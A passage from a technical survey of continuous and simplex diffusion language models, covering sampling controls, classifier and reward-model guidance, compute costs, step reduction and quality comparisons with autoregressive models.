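The reason is that sharpening the prediction strengthens both the preference for Canberra and the evidence from the noisy state. The sampler behaves as if the noise had been scaled by √T, but each run still starts from full-size noise, so more runs begin far enough on Sydney's side to end there. Scaling the starting noise by √T would give the expected 0.94. This correction is exact only for a single position, because in a longer text sharpening each position's probabilities differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts.

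Classifier-free guidance appears to do better than all of these controls. It exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. At a guidance scale of 4, AR-NLL was 3.927 and entropy was 7.157; at a scale of 8, they were 3.731 and 7.118. However, Dieleman and colleagues found that texts generated with high guidance scales often contain many repeated phrases. Entropy can stay high despite this repetition if it is calculated over tokens pooled from many samples, because each text may repeat a different phrase.

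### Temperature and penalties in Simplex Diffusion Models

Deschenaux and colleagues tested temperature on school maths problems that their model solves by writing short programs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 32.7 to 39.5 per cent with 64 steps, and from 45.8 to 49.0 per cent with 512. The smaller gain at 512 steps suggests that the extra steps already correct some of the bad draws that a low temperature prevents. For an autoregressive model, switching from ordinary sampling to always taking the most probable token raised accuracy from 52.6 to 62.6 per cent.

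For free-running web text, they changed the logits in four stages, adding each change to the ones before it. They began with 17 fixed temperatures between 0.20 and 1.28, combined with nucleus truncation at p = 0.92 or 0.96. Next they made the temperature fall during the run. With noise time t going from 1 to 0, the schedule is

$$T(t) = T_1\,(0.8 + 0.2\,t^{1.5})$$

so the temperature ends 20 per cent below its starting value $T_1$. Early draws are then more exploratory than late ones. Deschenaux and colleagues chose the two constants from early experiments and do not claim that they are optimal.

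The third change, a sequence frequency penalty, lowers the logit of every token that is already common in the current state:

$$\zeta_v \;\to\; \zeta_v - \lambda\log(1+c_v)$$

Here $\zeta_v$ is the logit of token v, and $c_v$ is the number of positions at which v has the highest probability in the state. With λ = 3, the penalty divides the odds of a token that leads at nine positions, relative to a token that leads at none, by 1,000. Autoregressive models can use the same penalty, but they count only the tokens they have already written. A diffusion model counts tokens at all 1,024 positions, including later ones and the position whose logits it is adjusting. The penalty therefore divides a token's odds by 8 even at the only position where it leads. Early in a run the leading tokens are mostly noise, so the penalty at first lowers the odds of a nearly random set of tokens.

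The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before it subtracts the penalty, so a λ of 6 at a temperature of 0.3 has the same effect as subtracting 1.8 log(1 + $c_v$) from the original logits.

The last change, a local frequency penalty, applies only to the token that leads the state at the position in question. It subtracts

$$\gamma\log\Big(1+\frac{\alpha_t V}{1-\alpha_t}\Big)$$

In uniform diffusion, this logarithm measures exactly how strongly a token's presence in the noisy text suggests that it was the original. With a vocabulary of 50,257, it is 6.2 at $\alpha_t = 0.01$ and 10.8 at $\alpha_t = 0.5$. The penalty reduces the advantage a token gets from already being in the state, so the token needs more support from the context to stay. The best settings used γ of 2 or 2.5 with final temperatures of 0.3 or 0.4. If this penalty is also applied after temperature scaling, it cancels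 between 60 and 100 per cent of that advantage, depending on the setting and the stage of the run.

The sequence penalty had by far the largest effect, and it also helped the masked, uniform and autoregressive models. The local penalty helped only the simplex model, closing its remaining gap to masked and uniform diffusion. It did not improve uniform diffusion, and it cannot affect a masked model that never revises its tokens. With all four changes, the simplex model reached a generative perplexity of 17.0 when its samples had the same entropy as real web text.

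Part of this improvement may be an artefact of the metric, because the sequence penalty directly discourages reusing tokens, and reuse lowers unigram entropy. An autoregressive model with the penalty scored better than real text on both perplexity and entropy, which led Deschenaux and colleagues to question whether this benchmark is a good test of small models.

### Banning a token

Dieleman and colleagues banned the end-of-sentence token in their autoregressive baseline so that every text would reach full length. In such a model, setting the token's logit to minus infinity before each draw is enough, and later tokens can adapt to the token drawn instead. In a diffusion model, the user can apply the ban at every step or only at the end, and the results can differ.

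In the earlier example, a sentence ends in either New York or Los Angeles with equal probability. If the user bans York but the sampler applies the ban only when it reads out the final tokens, about half the runs will already have settled on New York. In those runs, the first position keeps New and the second takes its next-best token, probably Angeles. No steps remain to correct the resulting "New Angeles".

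Suppose SSD-LM makes exact predictions and applies the ban before every projection. The second position always draws Angeles. The first still draws New about half the time at the start, because the network does not receive the ban as an input and the state is almost pure noise. As before, a state built from "New Angeles" favours neither city on average, so the first position has an even chance of switching to Los at each step. After it switches, both positions support Los Angeles, and at low noise the run almost never switches back. Of the runs that have "New Angeles" at the start of ten low-noise steps, only about one in 1,000 would still have it at the end.

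In CDCD, a ban removes the token from the weighted average. In the two-dimensional example, banning Canberra leaves Sydney with 0.75 and Perth with 0.25. The average moves from (0.5, 0.3) to (−0.25, 0.75), and the step from (2, 1) ends at (0.875, 0.875) instead of (1.25, 0.65). The new endpoint is equally far from Canberra and Sydney, while the ordinary one is much closer to Canberra. Later steps keep moving the state away from Canberra, and the network can adjust the other positions to match. The ban must also cover the final pass, because CDCD Selects its tokens from a new softmax, where Canberra could still have the highest probability.

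Both calculations assume exact predictions, and a trained network may predict less accurately from states that a ban has shifted. Nucleus truncation offers some indirect evidence that networks can handle such shifts, since it sets the logits of all tokens outside the nucleus to minus infinity at every step, and SSD-LM and Simplex Diffusion Models both produce usable text with it. However, it removes only unlikely tokens. Banning a token to which the network gives a high probability is a larger intervention, especially late in a run, when the state already points to that token and the remaining probabilities are tiny.

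## Steering with classifiers, reward models and other language models

A ban or a frequency penalty needs a list of tokens to change, but a property like positive sentiment depends on the whole text and has no such list. For example, "not bad at all" is praise even though it contains "bad". A text classifier can score such properties, and the gradient of its score with respect to the logits gives a direction in which to change the logits. SSD-LM's design makes this possible with existing classifiers.

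### From a classifier's score to the logits

At each diffusion step, SSD-LM predicts logits z for every position in the block. Before the projection, guidance adds these operations:

1. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$, which weight the classifier's own embedding table. The result at each position is an average, $h = \sum_i p_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the classifier's embedding of token i.
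2. The classifier processes these averages together with the context and returns a score f for the wanted attribute.
3. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the gradient of f with respect to the logits, and the sampler adds a multiple of it:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z + \lambda\,\nabla_z f$$

The sampler then projects the new logits and repeats the procedure at the next step with a new prediction. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

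The classifier must use the same tokenizer as the language model, so that each vocabulary index refers to the same token in both. Han and colleagues point out that RoBERTa shares its tokenization with GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT, which widens the choice of classifiers. Diffusion-LM instead needs a new classifier for its learned embeddings.

The chain rule gives the size of each change. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to h at one position, then

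$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} = p_i\; g\cdot(c_i - h)$$

The product $g\cdot c_i$ approximates how strongly token i indicates the attribute. Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and the model gives "fine" a probability of 0.5, "great" 0.3 and "awful" 0.2. If $g\cdot c_i$ is 0, 2 and −2 for these words, its probability-weighted average is 0.2, and the gradients with respect to the logits are −0.10, 0.54 and −0.44. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12.

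Because of the factor $p_i$, unlikely tokens hardly move. "Superb", with a probability of 0.001 and a value of 4, would gain only about 0.004. Guidance therefore mostly reorders words that are already plausible, which helps keep the text fluent. Conditioning on the attribute with Bayes' rule would instead multiply each token's probability by the probability of the attribute given that token, without the extra factor $p_i$. If the values above were log probabilities of the attribute, up to a constant, the exact result would be 0.18 for "fine", 0.81 for "great" and 0.01 for "awful".

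### Sentiment control in SSD-LM

Han and colleagues tested guidance on 15 short prompts, such as "The movie" and "The city". They generated 20 continuations per prompt for each of two target sentiments, 600 texts in all. The guiding classifier was a public model trained on more than 58 million Twitter examples. They scored the results with a different classifier, trained on Yelp reviews, because text optimised for one classifier will score well on it. The table compares methods at a length of 50 tokens, with perplexity measured using GPT-2-xl.

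| Method | Custom model needed | Accuracy, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | Language model | 99.2 | 107.3 |
| DExperts | Language model | 94.8 | 37.1 |
| SSD-LM | None | 94.1 | 23.1 |
| MuCoLa | Classifier | 86.0 | 27.8 |
| DAPT | Language model | 79.8 | 57.2 |
| M&M LM | None | 68.6 | 122.3 |
| PPLM | Classifier | 60.7 | 29.0 |
| FUDGE | Classifier | 59.1 | 8.4 |

SSD-LM is almost as accurate as DExperts, which needs language models trained for the desired attribute. SSD-LM's accuracy is more than 25 points higher than that of M&M LM, the only other method compared here that accepts off-the-shelf classifiers. GeDi is more accurate than SSD-LM, but its perplexity is over four times as high. SSD-LM's text is less varied, with 46 per cent distinct words compared with 56 for DExperts and 71 for GeDi.

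SSD-LM compares less well on shorter texts. At 12 tokens, its accuracy was 79.3 per cent, below GeDi (93.6), MuCoLa (89.0) and DExperts (87.4). Han and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers but tuned SSD-LM over control weights from 0 to 2,000 and several sampler settings. Larger weights improved accuracy but raised perplexity.

SSD-LM's accuracy according to its guiding classifier was 90.5 per cent at 12 tokens and 99.0 per cent at 50, which was 11 and 5 points higher than according to the other classifier. The difference between tweets and reviews may contribute to this gap, as may text that satisfies the guiding classifier without expressing the sentiment clearly. For M&M LM at 50 tokens, the gap was 25 points.

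### Reward models in TESS 2

*TESS 2* extends the method to a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number R for the quality of the response. Its developers trained a reward model from Mistral-7B, which ensures a matching tokenizer, on pairs of responses with a known preference. For a prompt x, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

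$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. During generation, the sampler changes the predicted logits $\hat s$ by

$$\hat s \;\leftarrow\; \hat s + \eta\,\nabla_{\hat s}\, R\big(E\,\text{softmax}(\hat s)\big)$$

where E is the reward model's embedding table and η is the guidance coefficient.

A guidance coefficient of 0.25 raised TESS 2's score by 3 points, from 63.1, on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers. That closed about a fifth of the gap to Mistral, which scores 77.1 after training on the same instructions. Somewhat higher coefficients still gave a small gain. Much higher ones produced nonsense, mostly dashes, which the reward model nonetheless scored highly.

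This failure is possible because preference training compares one real response with another and does not constrain the scores of text that no one would write. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, found the same danger in masked diffusion models. They applied several gradient updates at each denoising step and scored the finished text with both the reward model and a separate judge. Increasing the number of updates from one to three or four generally helped. Beyond four, the judge's scores collapsed, although the reward on one benchmark kept rising up to about five updates. Users therefore have to tune the guidance strength using a measure other than the reward.

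### Small changes and the argmax projection

TESS 2 projects with argmax, so a change to the logits affects the projection only if it changes the top token. In the film example, "fine" remains the top token until λ reaches about 0.8. At λ = 0.5, guidance therefore has no effect on an argmax projection, but with SSD-LM's sampling projection, without truncation, it raises the probability of drawing "great" from 30 to 38 per cent.

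Repeating the guidance may not solve this, because each step computes new logits, so changes that were too small at one step do not add up in the projection. They can carry over only through self-conditioning, and only if the sampler feeds back the guided logits.

The gradient also shrinks as the prediction becomes confident. With two candidate tokens, one of probability p, the change in their log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 this change is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and guidance would have to overcome a log-odds difference of 4.6 to change the top token. Guidance in TESS 2 therefore probably works mainly by choosing between tokens with nearly equal probabilities before the text settles. A few such choices can matter because each new token changes the input for every other position, and the gain on AlpacaEval shows that guidance does change some of the output.

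### Averages of tokens as classifier input

Classifiers and reward models are trained on the embeddings of real tokens, not on averages of those embeddings, which can lie near an unrelated word. This mismatch should matter most early in sampling, when the probabilities are spread over many tokens.

Tejaswi and colleagues tested this objection on the masked models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. One of their baselines uses averaged embeddings, as TESS 2 does. Another, called APS, samples a real token at each hidden position and evaluates the reward on those tokens, but applies the gradient as if the input had been the average. The reward model then receives familiar input, but the gradient belongs to a different point. Their own method, EntRGi, mixes the two inputs according to the entropy H of the prediction:

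$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{average}} + w\,e_{\text{sampled}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(p)}{\log V}$$

They generated four answers per prompt with Dream and recorded the highest and the average reward. The figures below are means over their three benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Method | Highest, temperature 0.1 | Average, temperature 0.1 | Highest, temperature 0.7 | Average, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
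| No gradient | 1.08 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 1.17 |
| Averaged embeddings | 2.07 | 1.38 | 3.90 | 1.88 |
| Sampled tokens (APS) | 3.11 | 1.25 | 3.53 | 1.28 |
| Mixture (EntRGi) | 3.23 | 1.42 | 4.02 | 1.88 |

Averaged embeddings clearly beat no guidance, so their gradients are useful even though the inputs are unfamiliar. They also give a higher average reward than sampled tokens at both temperatures. Sampled tokens do better only on the highest reward among the four answers at the lower temperature, probably because random sampling makes the answers more varied. At a temperature of 0.7, EntRGi improves the highest reward only slightly over plain averaging and does not improve the average reward.

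The formula partly explains the small difference. The maximum entropy for this vocabulary is about 11 nats, so an even split between two tokens, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, gives w = 0.06. EntRGi's input is then almost entirely the average, even though the reward model could give an inaccurate score to an average of two opposite words.

These results may understate the problem for TESS 2. In a masked model, the positions already revealed contain real tokens, while in TESS 2 every position holds an average throughout the run, even if that average is close to a single token late in the run.

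Tejaswi and colleagues also relaxed the shared-tokenizer condition by giving tokens missing from the reward model's vocabulary an embedding of zero. LLaDA shares only 45 per cent of its vocabulary with one of their reward models and 55 per cent with the other, but averaged embeddings still raised the highest reward by 0.47 to 0.95.

Another solution is to avoid averages. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for block diffusion that places each candidate token in the sequence and multiplies its probability by a power of the classifier's probability for the desired class. This follows Bayes' rule more closely than a gradient on the logits does, and a rare but suitable word can gain as much as a common one. But the classifier must score every candidate, and it does so while the other positions in the block are still noisy.

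### Combining two language models in SSD-2

Another language model can also steer the text, without a gradient. In *David helps Goliath*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2023) scaled SSD-LM up to 13 billion parameters under the name SSD-2 and combined it with a version about 100 times smaller. The combination was designed for a user who can't run the large model and doesn't want to send it private documents. The large model receives only the instruction, while the small one also receives a document.

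Both models process the same noisy block, and the sampler averages their logits at every step, before the projection:

$$z = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,\big(2\,z_{\text{small, with document}} - z_{\text{small, without}}\big)$$

Subtracting the prediction that the small model makes without the document gives extra weight to tokens that the document makes more likely. At λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 for the large model, 0.4 for the small model with the document and −0.2 for the small model without it.

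For comparison, Han and colleagues combined two autoregressive OPT models of the same sizes with the same formula, one token at a time. The instructions came from the Dolly dataset, and related Wikipedia passages stood in for the private documents. GPT-3.5 rated the answers out of 10:

| Quality | OPT, large model alone | OPT, combined (λ = 0.2) | SSD-2, large model alone | SSD-2, combined (λ = 0.2) |
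|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 9.76 | 9.61 | 9.72 | 9.91 |
| Factuality | 9.64 | 9.51 | 9.34 | 9.63 |
| Informativeness | 9.30 | 9.12 | 8.97 | 9.33 |
| Coherence | 9.61 | 9.37 | 9.41 | 9.65 |
| Understandability | 9.66 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 9.72 |

Adding a small model improved SSD-2 on every measure and made OPT worse on every measure. SSD-2's small model scored lower than OPT's when each worked alone, so the gain did not come from having a better small model. Han and colleagues attribute it to repeated averaging over a whole block, which lets later words influence earlier ones. But the large SSD-2 model also started from lower scores, so it had more to gain from a relevant document. The differences are small because the ratings are close to the maximum.

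Nine annotators then compared the combined systems on 94 prompts, preferring SSD-2 on 43 and OPT on 25, with 26 draws. Both systems used λ = 0.2, a setting that makes OPT worse, so the comparison does not show that SSD-2 would beat the large OPT model alone. Users also have to search for a good λ, which stays fixed during a run even though the best value may change as the noise falls.

### Steering without a vocabulary-sized state

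Han and colleagues consider this kind of fusion straightforward only for models like SSD-2, because models that diffuse embeddings have different embedding spaces at different sizes. Two CDCD models with the same vocabulary could average their predicted logits, but each would need its own state because neither could process the other's noisy embeddings.

Classifier guidance has no such obstacle, because the classifier receives the prediction, not the state. CDCD could pass its softmax output to a classifier with the same tokenizer, as SSD-LM does. The sampler would then add the classifier's gradient to the logits and recompute the average embedding. Suppose guidance in the earlier two-dimensional example moves 0.05 of the probability from Canberra to Sydney. The average moves from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.45, 0.35), and the step from (2, 1) ends at (1.225, 0.675) instead of (1.25, 0.65). An argmax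 projection would discard this change.

Guidance can also change the state directly. For a wanted property y, the score of the noisy data given y is

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The second term requires backpropagation through the language model itself, because the state affects the token probabilities only through that network.

*Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) applies this approach to Plaid, whose state has only 32 numbers per position. The paper's tool, Diffinity, makes the output match a regular expression, such as a pattern for valid JSON, without a trained classifier. It converts the expression into an automaton, a set of states linked by permitted tokens, and calculates the probability that tokens drawn from Plaid's predictions would lead to an accepting state.

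Take a pattern that allows only "cat" and "cut", with one token per letter. If the model gives "c" a probability of 0.7 at the first position, "a" 0.3 and "u" 0.5 at the second, and "t" 0.5 at the third, the probability of a match is

$$0.7 \times (0.3 + 0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.28$$

The sampler moves the noisy embeddings along the gradient of this number's logarithm. A token in the real vocabulary can span several letters, so the automaton must also accept every way of dividing a valid string into tokens. The objection to averaged embeddings does not apply here because the calculation uses the probabilities directly.

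Across 180 constraints on JSON and ordinary language, Diffinity satisfied between 68 and 96 per cent, with only a small increase in perplexity. It reached up to 70 per cent on the most complex JSON patterns, so guidance makes valid output more likely but does not guarantee it.

Kim and colleagues describe their calculation as exact, but it treats positions as independent. In the earlier example of New York and Los Angeles, Diffinity would give a valid city name a probability of only 0.5 at pure noise, even though the finished text would always contain one. The estimate becomes more accurate as the noise falls.

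Recent work on continuous models also includes guidance with no external classifier. Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, attach a small network, called a probe, to an early layer of a frozen model and train it to make the same prediction as the full model. The probe's prediction $x_{\text{weak}}$ is worse, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two:

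$$x_{\text{guided}} = x_{\text{strong}} + (\lambda-1)\,(x_{\text{strong}} - x_{\text{weak}})$$

The probe uses about 2 per cent of the model's compute. At an entropy of 5.40, it lowered generative perplexity from 38 to 23 for the largest version of ELF, a model whose states are learned latent vectors. For FLM, which works directly on tokens, perplexity fell from 79.3 to 65.2. This guidance therefore works with both types of state, but it improves fluency in general and cannot select a property such as positive sentiment. Its effect also depends on the probe's design. For FLM, a probe narrower than the main model raised perplexity above the unguided level, to 85.9.

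## The cost in memory, steps and time

A model with a vocabulary-sized state has to store that state and run the network on it many times. The memory for the state depends on the vocabulary size, the computation per pass mostly on the size of the network, and the number of passes on the sampler. In most published results, the number of passes has been the biggest obstacle.

### The size of the state

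The table compares states for a passage of 2,048 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| State | Numbers per position | Total numbers | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits or a point on the simplex | 32,000 | 65.5 million | 262 MB |
| Embedding of width 4,096 | 4,096 | 8.4 million | 34 MB |
| CDCD's embedding | 256 | 0.5 million | 2 MB |

These figures cover only the state. CDCD also predicts a softmax over the vocabulary, so each pass produces 65.5 million logits. An autoregressive model needs only 32,000 at a time when generating text. TESS feeds back its previous prediction, so a simple implementation holds three vocabulary-sized arrays, or about 0.8 GB.

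This much memory is manageable for one passage and a large network. An autoregressive Mistral-7B stores 65,536 numbers per token to avoid repeating earlier computations, about twice as many as a logit vector contains. Memory becomes a bigger problem in batches, since the states alone take 8.4 GB for 32 passages.

SSD-LM keeps its state small by working in blocks. A block of 25 positions, with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, needs 1.26 million numbers. TESS uses logits only for the output, so a 120-token summary needs about 6 million numbers.

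### The work in each step

An ordinary language model looks up a token's embedding by copying one row of a table. SSD-LM and TESS instead take a weighted average of all V rows, which takes V × d multiplications per position for embeddings of width d. The output layer already uses that many multiplications to compute the logits, so the averaging adds the same number again.

The relative cost falls as the network grows. These estimates use the models' dimensions and ignore the comparisons that attention makes between positions:

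| Network | Input average, multiplications per position | Transformer layers | Output logits | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex Diffusion Model, 12 layers | 39 million | 85 million | 39 million | 31% |
| RoBERTa-large (SSD-LM) | 51 million | 302 million | 51 million | 15% |
| Mistral-7B (TESS 2) | 131 million | 7.0 billion | 131 million | 2% |

To avoid this product, Deschenaux and colleagues offer an argmax input, which looks up only the top token's embedding. This reduces the network's computation but does not shrink the state. The network also no longer receives the rest of the state, although self-conditioning can supply some of the missing information. Self-conditioning adds compute to each training step, so to keep total training compute equal, they trained the self-conditioned versions for only about 77 per cent as many steps.

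Generating random noise also takes computation. At 1,000 steps, SSD-LM draws about 50 million Gaussian numbers for each token of output. Dirichlet noise takes more computation, because the usual method draws a Gamma variable for every vocabulary entry and divides each one by their sum. For 1,024 positions and GPT-2's vocabulary, this method needs about 51 million Gamma draws per step.

Deschenaux and colleagues found the Gamma sampler in JAX, the software library they used, either slow or approximate, partly because it creates separate random keys for every value. They wrote an exact version that avoids this. Their new way of generating random numbers was 3.8 times faster in a small CPU benchmark with a million values. CDCD's standard sampler avoids the problem because it draws noise only once, at the start.

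### Why key-value caching does not carry over

Attention computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which other positions use to find and read information. In an autoregressive model, each token attends only to earlier tokens, which never change, so its key and value stay the same and the model can cache them. Each new token then requires computation at only one position.

In a diffusion model, the noisy input changes at every step. Attention runs in both directions, so a fixed prompt's positions attend to the noisy ones, and even the prompt's keys and values can change. Dieleman and colleagues note that each step therefore needs a full pass over the whole sequence. Generating 256 tokens in 200 steps means processing 51,200 positions, compared with 256 for an autoregressive model with a cache.

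The difference in running time is smaller than this ratio of 200. When an autoregressive model writes a single text, the processor must load all the network's weights for every token and uses them at only one position. A diffusion model loads the weights once per pass and uses them at all positions in parallel. This advantage shrinks when a server handles many texts together, because an autoregressive model can then use each load of the weights for all of them.

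A model can still cache some computation if finished text cannot attend to text that is still noisy. CDCD's translation model has a separate encoder for the source sentence, so the model could run the encoder once and reuse its output. A model that generates text in blocks can also cache finished blocks if they cannot attend to later ones. However, Deschenaux and colleagues found that their full-sequence model solved more maths problems than a version with 32-token blocks at the same number of passes. That comparison does not count any computation saved by caching.

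### Measured decoding times

Han and colleagues reported in 2022 that SSD-LM, the first logit-space model, took 25 seconds to generate 25 tokens from a 50-token prompt. It was slow because it used 1,000 steps, each taking about 25 milliseconds.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later timed SSD-LM, TESS and BART, an autoregressive model that turns a source text into an output text. The diffusion models used 100 steps, and all the tests ran on one Nvidia A100 processor. Times are in seconds:

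| Output tokens | SSD-LM, blocks of 25 | SSD-LM, blocks of 200 | BART | TESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 112.7 | 17.9 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 4,000 | 2,933.4 | 391.1 | 62.4 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 | 4,945.1 | 652.2 | 89.4 | 73.8 |

TESS was slower than BART below about 1,000 tokens and slightly faster at 2,000. To generate 4,000 tokens, BART needs 4,000 passes of about 16 milliseconds each, while TESS needs 100 passes of about 550 milliseconds each. SSD-LM with blocks of 25 tokens needs 16,000 passes, because it runs all 100 steps for each of 160 blocks.

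TESS's speed advantage over BART depends on using only 100 steps. At 1,000 steps, the setting for its main generation results, it would take about ten times as long and be slower than BART at every length in the table. The test measured only speed, so it does not show that TESS can write good 4,000-token outputs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues enlarged the models' position tables to allow outputs that long, but they had trained TESS on outputs of at most 128 tokens.

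### Quality with fewer steps

How far a user can cut the number of steps depends on the task. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured ROUGE-L at three settings:

| Model and task | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS, paraphrase | 62.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| TESS, simplification | 58.4 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| TESS, question generation | 38.8 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| TESS, summarisation | 35.6 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
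| SSD-LM, question generation (steps per block) | 33.0 | 36.7 | 38.5 |

TESS needs about 100 steps to generate summaries but only 10 to generate questions, where it matches BART's ROUGE-L score of 38.8. BART averages 74 passes on the question task. Summaries are longer and leave more choices open, so more positions have to be consistent with one another. With few steps, the sampler has fewer chances to fix combinations like "New Angeles". ROUGE-L may also understate how much quality is lost on the easier tasks, since a text can share many words with the reference and still contain an awkward phrase.

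When CDCD continues a prompt freely, its quality improves more steadily with the number of steps. In a small model, AR-NLL fell from 5.039 at 10 Euler steps to 4.546 at 50, 4.392 at 200 and 4.353 at 500, or generative perplexities of about 154, 94, 81 and 78. Entropy hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from less varied text. Dieleman and colleagues judged that 50 passes through the model can give reasonable quality.

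More steps help because the average embedding mixes many tokens at high noise, and a long Euler step moves the state towards that mixture before the network makes a new prediction. Heun's method corrects for this by taking a trial step, running the network again at the end of it and averaging the two directions, so each step requires two network passes.

With 10 Heun steps, or 20 passes, CDCD reached an AR-NLL of 4.350, which is better than its score with 200 Euler steps. But entropy fell from 7.237 to 7.044, below the 7.179 of human text, so part of the improvement comes from reduced variety. With 100 Heun steps, the results were almost the same as with 200 Euler steps.

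The spacing of the steps matters most when there are few steps. Deschenaux and colleagues compared evenly spaced steps with a schedule fitted to the training loss, similar in purpose to CDCD's time warping. For the simplex model with averaged embeddings, the fitted schedule raised accuracy on GSM8K by 18 to 19 points at 64 steps and by 9 to 11 points at 512. The fitted schedule did not help models with the argmax input.

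With the argmax input, self-conditioning and a temperature of 0.1, the simplex model solved 50.2 per cent of GSM8K problems with 512 passes and 57.0 per cent with about 8,000. The extra 6.8 points took about 16 times as much computation. A uniform diffusion model in the same tests became less accurate at about 16,000 passes, and Deschenaux and colleagues suggest that accumulated rounding errors were the cause.

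### Distillation into a few steps

Distillation trains a student model to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. Deschenaux and colleagues adapt distribution matching distillation, a method from image generation. The student learns to produce outputs that, once noised, have the same distribution as the teacher's noised outputs. Because it doesn't have to copy the teacher's path from a given starting noise, it can take much larger steps.

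The distilled simplex model solved 32.1 per cent of GSM8K problems with 8 passes, compared with about 6 per cent for the undistilled model. IDLM, a distilled discrete diffusion model, solved 21.4 per cent with 128 passes. The distilled simplex model's accuracy levelled off at about 40 per cent with 128 passes, while the undistilled model reached 45.8 per cent with 512. Distillation therefore helps most when the user can run only a few passes.

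The student's programs were also much less varied. Deschenaux and colleagues scored diversity using syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program. The score fell from 35.3 for the teacher with 512 passes to 17.5 for the student with 8. The teacher scored 40.0 with 8 passes, but most of those programs were wrong. The student probably lost diversity because this type of distillation usually penalises it heavily for outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, but only lightly for leaving out some of the teacher's good outputs.

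The accuracy test runs one program per problem, so this loss does not lower the score. It would matter to a user who generates several solutions and picks the best, because similar programs are likely to fail on the same problems.

### Stopping when the prediction settles

Many runs settle on their final tokens well before the last step, as those of DDLM, the reproduction of CDCD, did about halfway through. Lo Cicero Vaina and colleagues used this to halt generation early, with criteria such as:

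- **Entropy:** stop when the average entropy of the predicted distributions falls below a threshold.
- **Patience:** stop when the most probable tokens have stayed the same for a set number of steps.
- **KL divergence:** stop when consecutive predicted distributions differ by less than a threshold.

"Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early" reports that halting early cut generation time by 10 to 40 per cent on DDLM, SSD-LM and Plaid without a loss of quality. Checking when to halt adds little computation because the model already computes the distributions.

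In CDCD, the sampler can safely stop early and read out the tokens once almost all the probability at each position is on one token. The average embedding is then almost exactly that token's embedding, so the remaining steps only move the state towards it.

Stopping a 200-step run halfway keeps the steps small while tokens are still changing and skips only the steps after they have stopped. Planning a 100-step run instead makes every step larger, which raised AR-NLL from 4.392 to 4.448 in CDCD.

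A loose threshold can stop a run before the sampler has corrected its last mistakes. In SSD-LM's Cassini example, stopping with 500 of the 2,500 steps left would save 20 per cent of the steps but miss one later word change. Savings are also harder to achieve in batches, because texts settle at different times and the program must remove the finished ones to save any work.

### The expense of guidance

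Temperature, truncation and token bans add little computation to a pass. At every step, classifier guidance adds a forward pass through the classifier and a backward pass to find the gradient. Because the classifier's weights stay fixed, the backward pass computes gradients only for its inputs and activations, which takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

If the classifier is as large as the language model, each guided step takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary one. This applies to TESS 2, whose language model and reward model both come from Mistral-7B. Some reward-guidance methods use four gradient updates per step, which takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step. SSD-LM's sentiment classifier was much smaller than its language model, so guidance added relatively less compute per step. But Han and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 5,000 steps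 per block, so a 50-token text in two blocks needed 2,000 to 10,000 backward passes.

When guidance changes the state directly, as Diffinity does in Plaid, the backward pass through the language model roughly doubles the computation per step, even without a separate classifier. The program must also keep the network's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass finishes.

Classifier-free guidance needs no backward pass, but each step requires one prediction with the prompt and another without it. This doubles the number of forward passes, so 100 guided steps take about as much computation as 200 ordinary ones. In the version Deschenaux and colleagues describe for simplex models, the sampler multiplies powers of the two predicted distributions and renormalises.

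## Text quality against autoregressive and discrete diffusion models

Two design choices may lower the text quality of models like SSD-LM and CDCD, and a benchmark score can reflect both. These models give up left-to-right generation, as every diffusion model does, and they keep token probabilities in a continuous design. Only a comparison with other diffusion models can show whether the second choice lowers quality further. Few published comparisons separate the two effects.

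### Results from 2022 to 2025

In 2022, SSD-LM's 50-token continuations had a MAUVE score of 97.89, compared with 97.03 for GPT-2, a difference not much larger than the variation between random seeds. But the perplexity of SSD-LM's continuations was well above that of human text. SSD-LM also scored higher on MAUVE than a retrained Diffusion-LM, 87.22 to 46.11. Later embedding models do much better than Diffusion-LM, so this gap probably reflects Diffusion-LM's design more than a weakness of embeddings.

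TESS roughly matched BART at writing questions about a passage. Dieleman and colleagues trained a CDCD model with 1.3 billion parameters and also tested CDCD on translation, where its BLEU scores were lower than those of an autoregressive baseline.

TESS 2 can be compared more directly with a version of its base model, Mistral, trained on the same instructions. It scores 14 points lower on AlpacaEval, but this gap combines the effects of a short adaptation, parallel generation and the logit-space design. A masked diffusion model adapted from Mistral in the same way would have helped to separate these effects.

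### Why large vocabularies make Gaussian noise harder to use

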